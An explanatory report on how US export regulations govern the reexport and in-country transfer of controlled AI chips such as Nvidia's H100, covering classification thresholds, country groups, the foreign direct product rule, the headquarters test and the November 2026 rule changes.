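# Re-export and in-country transfer rules for controlled AI chips under US export regulations

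## The regulations, the agency and the chips they control

US export regulations continue to apply to an advanced AI chip after it leaves the United States. They cover sending the chip from one foreign country to another (a reexport) and changing its user or use within the same foreign country (an in-country transfer). In either case, the owner may need a US government license, even if no American takes part in the deal.

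A data center operator in Malaysia that owns 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which are widely used to train and run AI models, might want to sell them to another Malaysian company, a company in Indonesia, or the Malaysian subsidiary of a group based in Shanghai. US export regulations can treat each sale differently. To find out how they apply, the operator has to know how they classify the chips and group the destination country. It also has to know where the buyer and its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, have their headquarters.

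### The agency and its statute

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes the regulations, issues the licenses and investigates violations. Its stated mission is to advance "national security, foreign policy, and economic objectives". BIS does not always write the rules alone. In its press release on the newest chip rule, BIS (2026) credited the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

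BIS draws its main authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the president signed on August 13 of that year as part of the annual defense bill. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), a short amendment from April of that year, summarizes these powers. Section 1753 of the act authorizes the regulation of exports, reexports and in-country transfers, so the authority to control chips after the first shipment comes from Congress. Section 1754 lets BIS keep a list of controlled items and require licenses for them. Section 1762 exempts BIS from the usual requirement to publish a proposed rule and take comments before the rule takes effect.

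That exemption has allowed BIS to issue most of its major chip rules as "interim final rules", which take effect before BIS collects comments. The latest took effect on November 19, 2026, three days after BIS filed it for public inspection, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients. The comment period runs until January 19, 2027. Companies have complained about this process, and some asked for longer notice. BIS (2023) replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. Another commenter objected that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the first chip rule. BIS disagreed but then simplified the rule's central calculation.

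### How the regulations classify a product

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are in Parts 730 to 774 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 774 contains the Commerce Control List, which identifies certain items under the Commerce Department's jurisdiction (BIS, *Export Administration Regulations*, 2021). Each entry on the list has a five-character code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN).

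In 3A090, the entry for advanced chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods, as opposed to software (D) or technology (E). The last three digits identify the entry. The related entry 4A090 begins with 4, the category for computers. Letters after the code mark paragraphs within an entry. For example, 3A090.a and 3A090.b describe chips of different performance levels, and some rules apply only to 3A090.a.

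An entry also gives the reasons for control, such as "national security" or "regional stability". Each reason corresponds to a set of countries for which the item needs a license, so two products under neighboring codes can need licenses for quite different countries.

### The thresholds and the H100

In October 2022 BIS created 3A090, which controlled chips based on both their computing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market that had slower connections but about the same computing power. A year later BIS dropped the connection speed criterion and based the current paragraphs .a and .b on two other measures.

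The first measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. In each operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, which is the step that neural networks repeat most. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies. A chip performs more operations per second on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length offsets that advantage. The formula includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers' data sheets count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. A data sheet's figure therefore already includes the doubling and only needs to be multiplied by the bit length.

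For the H100, in the version built for large servers, Nvidia's figure is about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The sum is:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

At 16 bits the chip performs about half as many operations per second as at 8 bits, but each operation has twice the bit length, so the TPP is practically the same. The Malaysian operator's 1,000 chips have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million.

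The data sheet also shows a figure twice as high, which assumes "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its calculations. Under the technical notes to 3A090, as the Federal Register (2025) printed them in January 2025, only the dense figure counts for a chip that can calculate with or without sparsity. Under the same notes, if a chip reaches different TPP values at different bit lengths, the highest one counts.

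The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the "applicable die area". This is the area, in square millimeters, of the logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in all leading chips. An H100's die is about 814 square millimeters, which gives a density of roughly 19. The measure exists because a designer could easily avoid a TPP limit on its own by making small chips that each fall under the limit and wiring many of them together.

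The two measures combine as follows.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, first test | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a, second test | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b, first test | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b, second test | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A chip falls under a paragraph if it meets any one of that paragraph's tests. The H100's TPP is more than three times the threshold in the first test of 3A090.a, so its density makes no difference. Density decides the outcome for weaker chips. For example, a data center chip with a TPP of 2,000 and a die of 300 square millimeters has a density of 6.7 and falls under 3A090.a. With a die of 500 square millimeters, its density would be 4 and it would fall under 3A090.b. At 700 square millimeters, its density would be 2.9 and it would meet none of the tests.

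A chip's purpose matters only if its TPP is below 4,800. Below that limit, a chip neither designed nor marketed for data centers falls outside both paragraphs. This exempts most gaming hardware, though the most powerful gaming cards exceed the limit.

These numbers date from October 2023 and remain in force. The April 2026 amendment changed only a date in a note to 3A090.a, and Morrison Foerster's list of the changes in the November 2026 rule includes no new performance thresholds. That rule did tighten a presumption that applies to chip fabricators and packagers, not to owners of finished H100s. Since January 2025, fabricators and packagers have had to presume that certain advanced logic chips fall under 3A090.a, and they now have fewer ways to rebut the presumption for some of their customers.

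### Servers, boards and the ".z" entries

Few owners hold bare chips; an H100, for example, is normally mounted on a board inside a server. Installed chips are still controlled, because entry 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain a controlled chip. These items fall under 4A090.a if the chip meets 3A090.a, and under 4A090.b if it meets 3A090.b.

Many servers already had a different code before BIS began controlling AI chips. A server with encryption features, for example, may belong under 5A002 or 5A992, the entries for information security. In its 2023 rule, BIS dealt with these servers by adding a ".z" paragraph to nine existing entries: 3A001, 4A003, 4A004, 4A005, 5A002, 5A004, 5A992, and the software entries 5D002 and 5D992. The ".z" distinguishes versions that contain, or go with, a controlled chip or computer from ordinary products under the same code.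 BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the agency's guidance on advanced chips extends to 4A090.a and ".z" products with a 3A090.a chip inside.

When BIS moved powerful computers with advanced AI chips from the main part of entry 4A003 to its new ".z" paragraph, it accidentally removed the older national security control, which applied to every country except Canada. Only the narrower regional stability control remained, so a computer with an advanced AI chip could go to many countries more freely than one without. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) restored the older controls that April. A server can therefore need a license for reasons unrelated to AI, and its owner has to read the whole entry, not only the ".z" paragraph.

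*BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, an alert from the law firm Hogan Lovells, uses "advanced computing items" for everything in 3A090.a and .b, 4A090.a and .b and the related ".z" paragraphs. "Controlled AI chip" is a plainer name for the accelerators and servers in that group. The term excludes 3A090.c, which covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that feeds an AI processor. Paragraph .c applies to memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, but not to memory packaged with a logic chip whose main function is processing. The memory inside an H100 therefore needs no separate classification.

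The Malaysian operator's paperwork will probably show 4A090.a or a ".z" code. Either way, the batch consists of controlled AI chips at the stronger of the two levels.

### Country groups and the place of Macau

The same H100 may travel freely to one country and need a license for the next. The EAR sort countries into lettered groups, in a supplement to Part 740. Group A contains partners of the United States, with the closest in A:5 and a further set in A:6. Group D contains countries that raise some concern, and the number after the letter gives the kind:

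- D:1 is for national security concerns.
- D:4 is for concerns about missile technology.
- D:5 is for countries under a US arms embargo, among them China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

A country can be in several groups, and China is in D:1, D:4 and D:5. In October 2023 BIS extended the chip controls, which had previously applied to China and Macau, to every destination in D:1, D:4 or D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6. The extension covered countries not usually considered US adversaries, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It did not cover Israel, which was in D:4 but also in A:6.

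D:5 identifies companies as well as places, unlike D:1 and D:4. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country needs a license for controlled AI chips even when it receives them elsewhere. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* dates this requirement to November 2023. Among the operator's possible buyers, the Shanghai group's subsidiary therefore counts as Chinese even though it is in Malaysia. A subsidiary of a Saudi group does not trigger the same test, because Saudi Arabia is in D:4.

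Throughout the chip rules, BIS writes "Macau or a destination specified in Country Group D:5" because Macau is not in D:5. Although Macau is a Chinese territory, the EAR treat it as a separate destination, whereas they treat Hong Kong as part of China. A rule that named only D:5 would not cover a company headquartered in Macau.

Malaysia is in none of the three D groups. Until November 2026, its location alone created no license requirement for an H100, except under the AI diffusion rule, which BIS never enforced. BIS has now added Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the license requirement by name because it considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. Diversion means that chips end up with buyers who could not lawfully have received them. The requirement excludes companies with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent, provided that certain reports are filed.

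### Chronology

Advice about these rules goes out of date quickly, and its date is the first thing to check.

- In October 2022, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) imposed the first controls on advanced computing chips and the computers that contain them, along with a control on items for supercomputers in China.
- In October 2023, BIS introduced the present thresholds and the ".z" paragraphs and widened the range of countries and companies, with effect from November 17 of that year.
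- In January 2025, BIS published the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide license requirement for the most advanced chips, with compliance generally due on May 15, as Hogan Lovells noted in *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*.
- In May 2025, as Morrison Foerster recounts, BIS declared that the AI diffusion rule would go unenforced and promised a different regime in its place.
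- In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some exports to China and Macau, namely, as the law firm Pillsbury summarized the limits, products with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.
- In May 2026, after companies had asked whether the headquarters requirement had survived the retreat from the AI diffusion rule, BIS (2026) issued guidance that it had.
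- In November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added license requirements for five countries and for data centers that supply significant computing power to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau, and formally rescinded the AI diffusion rule.

In the November 2026 text, BIS also writes "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where its earlier rules wrote "artificial intelligence" or "AI", citing Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The new term does not require greater capability, so an ordinary H100 is an "advanced SI semiconductor".

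## When US law follows a chip abroad and which events it covers

BIS can regulate a sale between two Malaysian companies only if the chips are "subject to the EAR", the term for goods within its jurisdiction. Such chips do not always need a license. According to BIS's online guidance on reexports, many items subject to the EAR can move between foreign countries without one. An owner therefore has to determine first whether the chip is subject to the EAR and whether the planned deal is an event that the EAR regulate, and then whether that event needs a license.

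A chip outside the United States can be subject to the EAR if it is of US origin, if it is part of a foreign product with enough US content, or if it was made abroad with certain US technology, software or equipment. The use of US technology usually decides whether an AI chip is covered, because most leading accelerators are made in Taiwan.

### US origin and US content

A US-origin item stays subject to the EAR wherever it goes and however often it changes hands. If a company in Dublin buys an accelerator from a plant in Arizona and sells it five years later to a buyer in Nairobi, the resale still falls under the EAR. The US control system regulates foreign persons as well as Americans, according to the rule that set the present definitions of export, reexport and transfer (Federal Register, 2016).

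Foreign-made products can contain US parts. Under the de minimis rule, such a product is subject to the EAR if its controlled US-origin content exceeds a set share of its value:

US share = value of controlled US-origin content ÷ value of the foreign-made product

The limit is 25% for most destinations and 10% for Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, according to Hamamoto (2026), in *Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) Explained*, a column for exporters from the Japanese software company TIMEWELL. A US part counts as "controlled" in this calculation only if it would need a license to be shipped on its own from the United States to the product's destination. The same product can therefore be subject to the EAR when shipped to one country but not another.

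For example, a Mexican manufacturer might build a $300,000 server with $210,000 of US-made accelerators. If the accelerators would need a license for the server's destination, the US share is at least 70% and the server is subject to the EAR. If none of the server's US parts would need a license, the share is zero. A $2 million medical scanner with one $30,000 US-made accelerator and no other controlled US parts has a share of at most 1.5%, well below either limit.

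The de minimis rule rarely determines whether an AI server is subject to the EAR. An accelerator made in Taiwan does not count toward the server's US-origin content, even if an American company designed it. A server below the de minimis limit can still be subject to the EAR because of how it was made. BIS has also removed the de minimis allowance in some cases. Morrison Foerster notes that under the November 2026 rule, resellers cannot rely on the allowance when they know that the US-origin chips in a product are going to a data center covered by the new remote access controls.

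### The foreign direct product rule

A foreign direct product rule applies to a foreign-made item based on how it was made, regardless of the value of its parts, so it can cover a product with no US content. BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product Rules* (2022) put several of these rules into one section of the EAR, § 734.9. Paragraph (h), which BIS added in October 2022, applies to advanced computing items.

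Paragraph (h) combines a product test with a destination test. To meet the product test, as BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets it out, hardware must fall under 3A090, 4A090 or one of the related ".z" paragraphs. It must also have at least one of two links to US technology:

- The item is the direct product of technology or software that is subject to the EAR and falls under certain entries for electronics, computers, telecommunications or information security. A direct product is, roughly, what a company makes by using the technology or software directly.
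- The item comes from a plant outside the United States, and the plant or a "major component" of it is itself the direct product of US-origin technology or software under those entries.

BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, and its 2022 rule extends this to equipment used at any stage of production. A single machine for etching, inspecting or testing wafers can therefore bring the chips made with it under paragraph (h). Hamamoto points out that the machine can be made in any country, so a Japanese tool qualifies if its makers built it from the listed US technology.

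The H100 has both links. Nvidia develops its designs largely in the United States, and TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that fabricates the chip, uses American production equipment. A finished chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia is therefore subject to the EAR throughout, even if it never enters the United States. The same applies to comparable chips from non-American designers. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS judged it "extremely challenging" to exceed its original chip thresholds without US technology, software and tools. If that is right, paragraph (h) covers nearly every chip powerful enough to be controlled.

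In 2022 the destination test covered only China and Macau. BIS widened it in November 2023 to match the new list of countries and companies in the license requirement, and the AI diffusion rule then made it worldwide. The worldwide wording stayed in the regulations after BIS stopped enforcing that rule, and Hamamoto still found it there on October 1, 2026. BIS had said in July that it was enforcing the license requirement only for the 2023 list of countries and companies.

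The November 2026 rule formally rescinded most of the AI diffusion rule but, as Morrison Foerster reports, kept the worldwide scope of paragraph (h). Without that scope, the new license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries would have missed many of the chips that BIS wanted to control. Under the 2023 wording, a Taiwanese-made H100 on its way to a Malaysian-owned data center in Malaysia was outside paragraph (h), so a license requirement for Malaysia would have applied only if the chip was subject to the EAR for another reason. The 2023 wording is easy to mistake for current law because it appears in a copy of § 734.9 on BIS's website that is dated November 2024 and labeled "current regulation".

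A chip can be subject to the EAR anywhere in the world without every transfer requiring a license. For example, the German owner of an H100 in Germany can often sell it to another German company without one, even though the chip is subject to the EAR. Section 734.9 covers far more than AI chips when a company with a footnote 1 or footnote 4 designation on the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted foreign parties, takes part in a deal. In those deals, foreign-made products with the necessary link to US technology are subject to the EAR whatever their classification.

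### From the foundry to the data center

Once a chip is subject to the EAR, each later step may or may not be regulated. Suppose a designer in California orders an accelerator from a foundry in Taiwan. A separate Taiwanese company packages it, a contract manufacturer in Mexico builds it into a server, and a Malaysian operator buys the server.

| Step | Legal event |
|---|---|
| The designer sends the design files to Taiwan | Export of technology |
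| The foundry fabricates the chip | None, but the chip is now subject to the EAR |
| The foundry delivers the chip to the packaging company in Taiwan | In-country transfer |
| The packaging company ships the accelerator to Mexico | Reexport |
| The manufacturer mounts it in a server | None, but the classification changes from 3A090.a to 4A090.a or a ".z" entry |
| The manufacturer ships the server to Malaysia | Reexport |
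| The operator installs the server and uses it as planned | None |
| The operator sells it to another user in Malaysia | In-country transfer |
| The operator sells it to a user in Indonesia | Reexport |

Under the EAR, the first shipment of a Taiwanese-made chip to another foreign country is a reexport, even though the chip was never exported from the United States. If a manufacturer in Mexico trucked a server containing the chip to Texas and flew it abroad from there, the flight would be an export. A stop on the way to a known destination is not a separate event, so shipping a server through Singapore to Malaysia counts as a reexport to Malaysia.

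The delivery to the packaging company fits the definition of a transfer less clearly than the other steps do, because that company will never use the accelerator. BIS nevertheless assumed in its January 2025 foundry rule that foundries can make in-country transfers, and the rule covers shipments "to or within" any destination.

### What foundries and packagers must presume

The January 2025 rule deals with a weakness at the start of this chain. A foundry knows which process it used to make a chip, but it may not know how powerful the finished product will be. BIS had told foundries to treat an order as suspicious if the product combined more than 50 billion transistors with high-bandwidth memory. It then found that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the 3A090 thresholds. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into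 a more powerful product. The design file may not help the foundry, because performance is hard to judge from it and a contract could bar the foundry from analyzing it.

BIS therefore turned to two facts that manufacturers can verify more easily: the production process and the transistor count. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that a logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometer or more advanced process falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centers. The January 2025 rule gave them three ways to overcome the presumption:

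- The chip's designer is one that BIS has approved, or one that counts as "authorized" under criteria in a note to 3A090.a.
- The foundry packages the chip itself and confirms that the transistor count is below a limit, generally 30 billion.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list packages the chip and confirms the count.

Smaller designers without approved status relied mainly on the transistor counts, according to an article in the South Korean trade newspaper *Electronic Times* (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*). The November 2026 rule removes that option for designers that are located, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. These designers need approved or authorized status. BIS wanted to stop Chinese-backed companies in Southeast Asia from ordering small dies in Taiwan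 or South Korea and combining them later.

One example is a Singapore start-up that designs a network chip with 10 billion transistors on a 7-nanometer process. Before November, an approved packaging company could count the transistors and ship the chip as an uncontrolled product. Now the start-up itself must be approved or authorized, or the manufacturers have to treat the chip as an AI accelerator. Designers can apply to BIS for approval until December 31, 2026. Under the April 2026 amendment, BIS may treat an applicant as authorized for 180 days after that date.

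### Export, reexport and transfer

Section 734.13 of the EAR defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States. Section 734.14 defines a reexport as an actual shipment or transmission of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. Both definitions include sending or taking an item "in any manner", so an engineer who flies from Kuala Lumpur to Jakarta with an accelerator card in a suitcase reexports it. The EAR also treats the release of technology or source code in one foreign country to a national of another as a "deemed" reexport, but this does not apply to chips.

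BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines an in-country transfer as "a change in end use or end user of an item" within one foreign country, with an exception that concerns only technology and software. The definition does not mention sale, ownership, possession or movement. A transfer can therefore take place without the chip moving, unlike a reexport, which requires the chip to cross a border.

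Elsewhere the EAR describe the end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item, which excludes forwarding agents and other intermediaries. But BIS's online guidance describes an in-country transfer as a shipment, transmission or release "from one person to another person" within a foreign country. That description would cover a delivery to a dealer but not a new use by the same owner. The regulation prevails over the guidance, but a careful owner would still check for a license requirement whenever an event fits either one.

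### Hard cases

If the Malaysian operator sells its 1,000 H100s to another Malaysian company that will run them itself, the end user changes and the sale is an in-country transfer, whether the servers move or the buyer takes over the hall where they stand. A sale to a dealer is less clear, because a dealer who only stores the chips is not an end user under the EAR's definition. On a strict reading, the transfer takes place when the dealer finds a customer who will use them. The guidance suggests that delivery to the dealer already counts as a transfer, which is the safer assumption for a seller who does not know where the chips will go next.

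When a company moves chips between its own sites, the move is a reexport only if it crosses a national border. An operator can move servers from Kuala Lumpur to Johor, in southern Malaysia, without making a transfer if it keeps using them for the same purpose, though a license may still restrict the location. Moving the servers on to the company's own data hall in Singapore is a reexport, even if nobody sells anything and the chips return a month later. Two subsidiaries of one parent are separate legal persons, so handing servers from one to the other within Malaysia changes the end user if the second subsidiary will run them.

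Section 734.16 does not mention leases, so whether it covers one depends on whether the user or the use changes. If a customer rents servers and takes them to its own building, the customer becomes the user and the lease is a transfer. If a bank buys the servers and leases them back to the operator, only the owner changes, so the definition does not cover the deal.

A lease is difficult to classify when the servers stay in the operator's hall and a customer has exclusive use of them over a network, because both the operator and the customer use the chips in the ordinary sense. On the related question of cloud services, BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud is not subject to the EAR, and it confirmed this view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley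 Rein. The November 2026 rule narrows that position for large customers from D:5 countries and Macau. For other customers, the 2009 opinion still suggests that remote use alone is not a transfer, but a contract that gives the customer physical control of the machines would weaken that argument.

The case is harder still if the Shanghai group buys all the shares in the Malaysian operator that owns the chips. The same company would continue to use the same chips for the same purpose, so on an ordinary reading of § 734.16 there is no transfer. Sections 734.13 and 734.14 support that reading, because they expressly treat a transfer of ownership or control of certain spacecraft as an export or reexport, and BIS did not write an equivalent for chips.

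However, the headquarters requirement covers chips "destined for" a company with a Chinese parent, according to the summary of BIS guidance in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). BIS could argue that the takeover makes the operator a different end user for this purpose. The wording of § 734.16 does not settle the dispute, and a buyer would be wise to ask BIS before closing the deal. The answer is clearer if the group buys the servers instead of the shares, because a new company then becomes the end user and the purchase is a transfer. Chips that the operator orders after a share sale are also clearly destined for a company with a Chinese parent.

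The same gap appears when a US company sells a Malaysian subsidiary. The subsidiary may have received its chips without a license because it had a US parent, and the definition of a transfer leaves unclear whether the change of parent affects chips the subsidiary already has.

A new use by the same owner can be a transfer, because § 734.16 covers changes in end use as well as end user. If a university bought its accelerators for weather forecasting and later assigned them to missile design, it would make an in-country transfer without moving or selling them. The definition does not specify how large the change must be. A company that switches from training a translation model to training an image model has probably not changed its end use for BIS's purposes. If a license or a statement to the seller describes the intended use, that description is the natural starting point for judging whether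 the use has changed. BIS has been specific about one kind of change. The November 2026 rule requires a license when a data center begins to supply significant computing power to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau.

Crushing chips on site probably isn't a transfer, because no new user receives them and destruction is hardly a new use, though § 734.16 does not address the point. Selling working boards to a recycler is riskier, because the recycler may repair and resell them. If the recycler will use the boards, or extract working chips for someone who will, the sale looks like a transfer. Shipping them to a recycler in another country is a reexport. It is unclear how damaged a chip must be before it is no longer controlled, but a repairable fault is unlikely to be enough, because the thresholds in 3A090 refer to theoretical performance.

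The AI diffusion rule would have limited the computing power that companies and countries could accumulate. BIS planned to stop counting chips toward those limits once they failed or were lost, damaged, relocated or resold, but this would not have released a lost or resold chip from the EAR.

### Objections to the reach of the rules

Other governments have disputed this kind of jurisdiction for decades. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, and that their American origin gave the United States no jurisdiction over the foreign companies that held them. The administration withdrew the measure within months. Paragraph (h) rests on a similar claim but extends it to products made with machines that are themselves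 products of US technology.

Companies in allied countries have a more practical complaint. Japanese exporters often ask Hamamoto why US rules should apply to a product that Japanese staff made in Japan for a Japanese customer. BIS's foreign direct product rules for Russia exempt shipments from Japan, which has similar restrictions of its own, and its rules for chipmaking equipment exclude certain shipments from 33 countries, but the advanced computing rule has no such exemption. In South Korea, 이 reports concern about how the narrowed presumption affects local foundries and packaging companies. Six of the 24 packaging companies that BIS had approved worldwide are Korean, and their approval is now less useful because they can no longer clear chips for many Southeast Asian designers.

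BIS justifies controlling chips abroad mainly by the risk of evasion. In its 2025 foundry rule, BIS described persistent attempts to obtain controlled chips through intermediaries and shell companies, and cited public reports of Chinese companies buying through foreign subsidiaries. A control that ended with the first delivery would be easy to avoid because a buyer in a third country could resell the chips. BIS also argues that the security risks justify the burden, and warned in the November 2026 rule that advanced computing power could support the development of weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

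These arguments explain why the United States wants to control resale abroad, but they do not answer the objection that a Malaysian or Korean company should answer to its own government for a domestic sale. Congress gave BIS authority under US law to regulate reexports and in-country transfers, but other countries are not bound to accept that authority. In practice, the rules' force abroad depends heavily on the value of access to American technology and markets. In the same November rule, BIS threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and stricter chip controls, and threatened to add foreign companies involved in evasion to the Entity List.

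The rules also give foreign manufacturers a reason to replace American tools and software. If a foundry made an advanced chip without any of the listed US technology, paragraph (h) would not cover the chip. Other countries can also use the same method. In October 2025 China announced license requirements for foreign-made products that contained small amounts of Chinese rare earths or depended on Chinese rare earth technology, though it suspended the requirements the following month.

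## When a reexport or in-country transfer needs a license

If a chip is subject to the EAR and a planned sale counts as a reexport or an in-country transfer, the seller has to find out whether the sale needs a license. Six questions, best taken in this order, give the answer:

1. Which ECCN covers the goods, and at which performance level?
2. To which country will the goods go, or in which country will they change hands?
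3. Where do the recipient and its ultimate parent have their headquarters?
4. Does anyone involved in the deal appear on a US list of restricted parties?
5. Does the seller know of an end use that the EAR restrict?
6. If any of these answers creates a license requirement, does a license exception remove it?

A sale that needs no license under one part of the test may still need one under another. Germany's location creates no license requirement for an H100, for example, but a sale there can still need a license if the buyer has a Chinese parent company or plans to use the chips in weapons research. When a sale needs a license for several reasons, the seller can cover them all in one application, but an exception that removes one reason does not remove the others.

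The rules in force on the day of the shipment or transfer apply, even if the contract dates from before November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster reports a conditional 30-day savings clause, but it covers only shipments that were already on their way, not servers still running in an operator's own data hall.

### Classification and destination

The main license requirement for controlled AI chips is in § 742.6(a)(6)(iii) of the EAR, which is part of BIS's regional stability controls. *Regional stability*, in the government's continuously updated online eCFR, shows how the paragraph read in June 2026. Part (A) required a license to send the stronger ".a" chips, such as the H100, to any country or to transfer them within it. Part (B), on the weaker ".b" chips, was narrower. It required a license only if the chips were going to, or changing hands in, a country that belonged to one of the three restricted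 D groups and was not also a partner in A:5 or A:6.

Part (A) was the AI diffusion rule's worldwide license requirement. It remained in the published regulations, although BIS was not enforcing it beyond the 2023 list of countries and companies. A German company reading the rule would have found a license requirement for a sale in Germany that BIS did not intend to enforce.

The November 2026 rule removed this mismatch. BIS rescinded the worldwide requirement, restored the earlier requirements for D:1, D:4 and D:5, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Together with the headquarters test, these changes give the following results for an H100.

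| Destination and recipient | License needed? |
|---|---|
| Any recipient in a D:5 country or Macau | Yes |
| Any recipient in a D:1 or D:4 country that is not also in A:5 or A:6 | Yes |
| Recipient in one of the five added countries | Yes, unless it has a US headquarters or ultimate parent and the seller files the required reports |
| Recipient elsewhere, with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau | Yes |
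| Any other recipient elsewhere | No, unless another control applies |

For the countries in the first three rows, the license requirement applies even if the recipient comes from a close US ally. A French bank needs a license to receive H100s at a data center in Saudi Arabia, which is in D:4, though it could receive them in Paris without one. The requirement also covers transfers within a country, so if the bank later sells the chips to another user in Saudi Arabia, that sale needs its own authorization.

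Paragraph (a)(6)(iii) sets no minimum quantity, so even a single H100 can need a license. Performance level may still matter. BIS put the five-country requirement in part (A), which in June covered only ".a" chips, but describes it as applying to "advanced SI items", a broader term. The owner of a ".b" chip in one of the five countries should therefore check the entries listed in the current paragraph.

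The older national security controls on some ".z" servers apply separately and can require a license even for a close ally such as Japan.

### The five added countries and the US exclusion

In its summary of the November rule, BIS justifies the new requirement by citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in the five countries. The Secretary of Commerce can designate more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. A seller therefore has to check the list for each sale, because a country could be added before delivery.

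The new requirement covers Singapore, although the 2023 requirement did not apply to Singapore or other members of Country Group A:6. Partner status no longer exempts a destination that BIS considers a likely route to China.

According to Morrison Foerster, the exclusion for a US headquarters or ultimate parent applies to the end user or the "ultimate consignee", the party that finally receives the goods. A parent from any other country does not have the same effect. The Malaysian subsidiary of a Japanese cloud company needs a license for an H100, while the Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company does not.

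The exclusion also applies only to the five-country requirement. An American cloud company still needs a license for its data center in the United Arab Emirates, which is in D:4. In Malaysia, the exclusion does not permit a sale that involves a listed party or a restricted end use.

Suppose the Shanghai group has a subsidiary headquartered in California that orders H100s for a site in Malaysia. The subsidiary needs a license because its ultimate parent is Chinese and the headquarters test applies separately. This is true even though the subsidiary seems to qualify for the exclusion as BIS summarizes it, which covers companies with a US headquarters *or* a US ultimate parent.

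*Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), an article from the small news site Bureaucracy Times, criticizes BIS for not explaining its evidence country by country. It points out that a large data center industry or a busy electronics trade does not show that a country tolerates diversion. It also argues that BIS has not shown how much of the problem new licenses would solve compared with better enforcement of existing rules. BIS issued the rule during a controversy over its investigation into possible export violations by Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, but the rule does not name Megaspeed as a reason.

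The criticism of the evidence is fair when applied to BIS's summary, which gives no figures or cases to support its conclusion about the five countries. Some of the evidence may come from investigations or intelligence that BIS cannot publish. Some public evidence supports the choice of Malaysia. The Star's *US imposes export restrictions on three M'sia-based entities* (2026) reports that, days after the rule took effect, the United States put seven Southeast Asian entities, three of them in Malaysia, on a trade restriction list over suspected diversion of advanced computing products. Those listings show that US officials had particular suspects in the region, but they don't establish that the risk is similar in all five countries, and they provide no evidence about Brazil.

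The requirement applies to every local buyer, including those with no connection to China. CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* (2026) reported that Indonesia's government began reviewing the possible effects within days and that analysts warned of consequences for investment and operations. BIS could answer that a license requirement lets it examine each buyer without banning sales. But even an honest buyer whose application succeeds faces delay and uncertainty that a US-owned competitor avoids.

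### The headquarters test

BIS introduced the headquarters test on November 17, 2023, closing off purchases through subsidiaries in countries without a license requirement. It first placed the test in § 744.23(a)(3), among the end-user controls, and applied it to both ".a" and ".b" chips. In January 2025, the AI diffusion rule moved the test for ".a" chips to § 742.6, where it became part of the new worldwide license requirement. The move made little practical difference while a worldwide requirement was expected, because every foreign buyer would have needed authorization anyway.

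Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI diffusion rule. This put the headquarters test in doubt for the strongest chips, because the only provision that still applied the test to them was part of that rule. If the test no longer applied, a seller could have delivered H100s to the Shanghai group's subsidiary in Malaysia without a license, but would have needed one for weaker ".b" chips, because the test for those had stayed in § 744.23. BIS probably did not intend this result, but companies had a basis in the text for asking whether they still needed a license for the strongest chips.

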